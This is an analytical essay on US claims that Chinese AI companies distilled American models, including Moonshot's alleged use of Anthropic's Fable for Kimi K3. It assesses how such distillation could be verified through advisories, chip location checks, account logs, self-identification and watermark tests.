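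On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from, and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

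The advisory gave outsiders more to examine than the earlier statements did. But the details reported in the press are conclusions, methods and warning signs, not account records that an independent analyst could test. The agencies may also have relied on the same company logs as Anthropic. If so, their advisory and Anthropic's statement are not independent of each other, just as the many reports from Curveball were not.

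China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI industry, and the six companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). According to the state-run Global Times, the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do use it. Elon Musk, for example, has acknowledged that his companies used OpenAI's models in developing Grok. But their use of distillation does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

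The best public evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models in the company's Qwen family. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. These papers show that distillation happened, but they do not show that anyone used false accounts, and a few thousand answers are far fewer than the agencies alleged.

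The agencies also attacked DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, saying it left out the cost of distilled data (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). DeepSeek had calculated the figure by pricing its chip-hours at $2 each, and had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Distilled data would not necessarily have added much. At $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The omission is large only if the "true cost" includes what American developers spent building the models that generated the data.

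DeepSeek accounted for a small share of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Online notes by ziyunli on Anthropic's statement give about 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Even at 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount DeepSeek reported using to train V3. That is far too little to replace ordinary training data, though a small set of good examples can matter late in training.

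### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Kratsios made a more specific claim in July 2026, after Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. He wrote on X that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond.

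Kratsios published no evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury did not explain what these were. Dir.bg's *Дистилацията на AI модели не обяснява успеха на китайския Kimi K3*, a Bulgarian summary of a TechCrunch article, quotes the researcher Braden Hancock as saying that Moonshot did not have enough time. He counted from 1 July, when he said Fable became publicly available. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot may have had 37 days instead of 15. That is still very little time to build a model of K3's size, but it might have been enough to add some of Fable's answers at the end.

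Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. His *How distillation is used today* explains that distillation helps most when a model learns to imitate example answers, typically about a million of them. Developers then train the model at length with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Lambert argues that the strongest models are too expensive to use as teachers at that stage, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher anyway. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

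Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, disagrees about Fable but agrees about the limits of distillation. He thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable in particular, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". He discusses a report that K3 was oddly weak at hacking for a model so good at programming. Training on Fable's answers could explain this, because Fable refuses many hacking requests, but Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking. Neither writer had Moonshot's training records.

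The advisory combines claims about how much the companies distilled and how much it helped them, but the companies could have sent millions of requests and gained little. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results, but only the developer has the data needed.

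### Sales and customs records

Nvidia and its distributors know which chips they sold and to whom, and customs offices record where shipments went. Dated invoices could show whether DeepSeek bought its H800s before the rules changed.

Such records can wrongly suggest smuggling or fail to reveal it. In Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Many customers only handle their invoices there, so someone who saw just the billing figure might wrongly suspect smuggling on a huge scale. A record of a genuine delivery to Malaysia does not show where the server went next, and a shell company looks like any other customer on an invoice. Serial numbers from servers in DeepSeek's data centers could connect the company to particular sales, but US officials have no right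 to go in and read them.

### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help show where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds.

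The owner can slow a reply down but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or a poor connection. The system's main weakness is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracts the key can leave a device in Singapore to send replies in the chip's place and take the chip to China.

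Even an accurate location report may miss the main problem, which is remote use by Chinese companies. According to Patria.cz, Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asian data centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies. A chip there would correctly report that it was in Thailand or Malaysia, but not that its user was in China. To test Kratsios's claim about Moonshot and Thailand, investigators would need the data centre's customer records. Any chips that DeepSeek acquired in 2022 or 2023 would also lack features that manufacturers build into later ones. Inspectors could count those chips instead, as under a chip register, but only with China's agreement.

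In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers had introduced that May, would require the checks for export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. By then Nvidia had developed optional location software, which is little use against smugglers because they can decline to install it. Location checks could also deter lawful buyers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking. In November 2026 the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

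### Account and traffic logs

American developers' logs are the most direct evidence of distillation campaigns. They record each account's prompts, when they were sent and the model's responses. Anthropic said it had linked accounts to the Chinese companies through IP addresses and other metadata. The warning signs in the September advisory include accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and many accounts that behave the same way.

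Volume alone is weak evidence. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months. A business that runs Claude automatically may also use it all night, and a transfer station may serve thousands of ordinary Chinese customers as well as an AI developer. Coordination between accounts is better evidence, especially if they split one large set of questions.

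False positives could be common even with a good detector. For example, a provider might have ten million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillation campaigns. A detector that flagged 90% of those and 1% of the rest would flag 22,500 accounts correctly and 99,750 wrongly, so only 18% of the flagged accounts would belong to campaigns. The agencies advised providers that they could move suspected accounts to weaker models without telling the customers. Innocent customers would then get worse answers without knowing they had anything to appeal.

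Logs also cannot show what happened to the answers after they left the provider. Moonshot might have trained K3 on them, or only compared them with K3's own answers. Evidence from inside the company could settle this. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, among other measures, and note that findings from national intelligence are harder for third parties to verify. An engineer who had worked on the "sophisticated internal platform" that Kratsios described could explain what it did, though speaking up in China would carry a serious risk.

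American developers could let a security-cleared reviewer from a third country examine a sample of their logs, including those of accounts the developers had investigated and cleared. The reviewer could check whether the evidence linking accounts to Chinese companies was convincing without publishing customers' conversations or detection methods.

### Traces in a model's answers

K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers. Lambert attributes such behaviour to training on Claude's outputs. China-US Focus suggests that a user's settings or prompt are a more likely cause. Researchers can rule that out by running the model themselves with no special instructions. Even then, a model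 might have learned to do this from conversations with Claude that people posted online. K3's use of the name doesn't show which version of Claude wrote any text it was trained on, or whether Moonshot obtained that text improperly.

Similar style is weak evidence that one model has copied another's abilities. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that a distilled model may imitate its teacher's style without gaining the underlying skill. Researchers looking for signs of distillation also need control models, including some whose developers are known not to have used Claude, because models trained on the same public text will share many phrases even without distillation.

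A deliberate watermark would be stronger evidence. Suppose a developer secretly marks its model's answers by favouring one of two equally good words in each of 1,000 situations. An unrelated model should make the same choice about 500 times. If a rival model does so 560 times, the probability of at least that much agreement by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that training on watermarked text could leave detectable traces even when it made up only 5% of the training data.

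A watermark test can still give a misleading result if the marked answers have spread across the internet, or if the rival trained on the output of another model that had been trained on them. The developer could reduce this risk by giving each group of suspicious accounts its own pattern. It could publish a hash of each pattern before the rival released its model, as Anthropic does with undisclosed software flaws, and reveal the pattern afterwards so outsiders could run the test. A match would connect specific accounts to the rival's model, but failing to find one would not clear the rival, which could have removed the pattern by rewording the answers before training.
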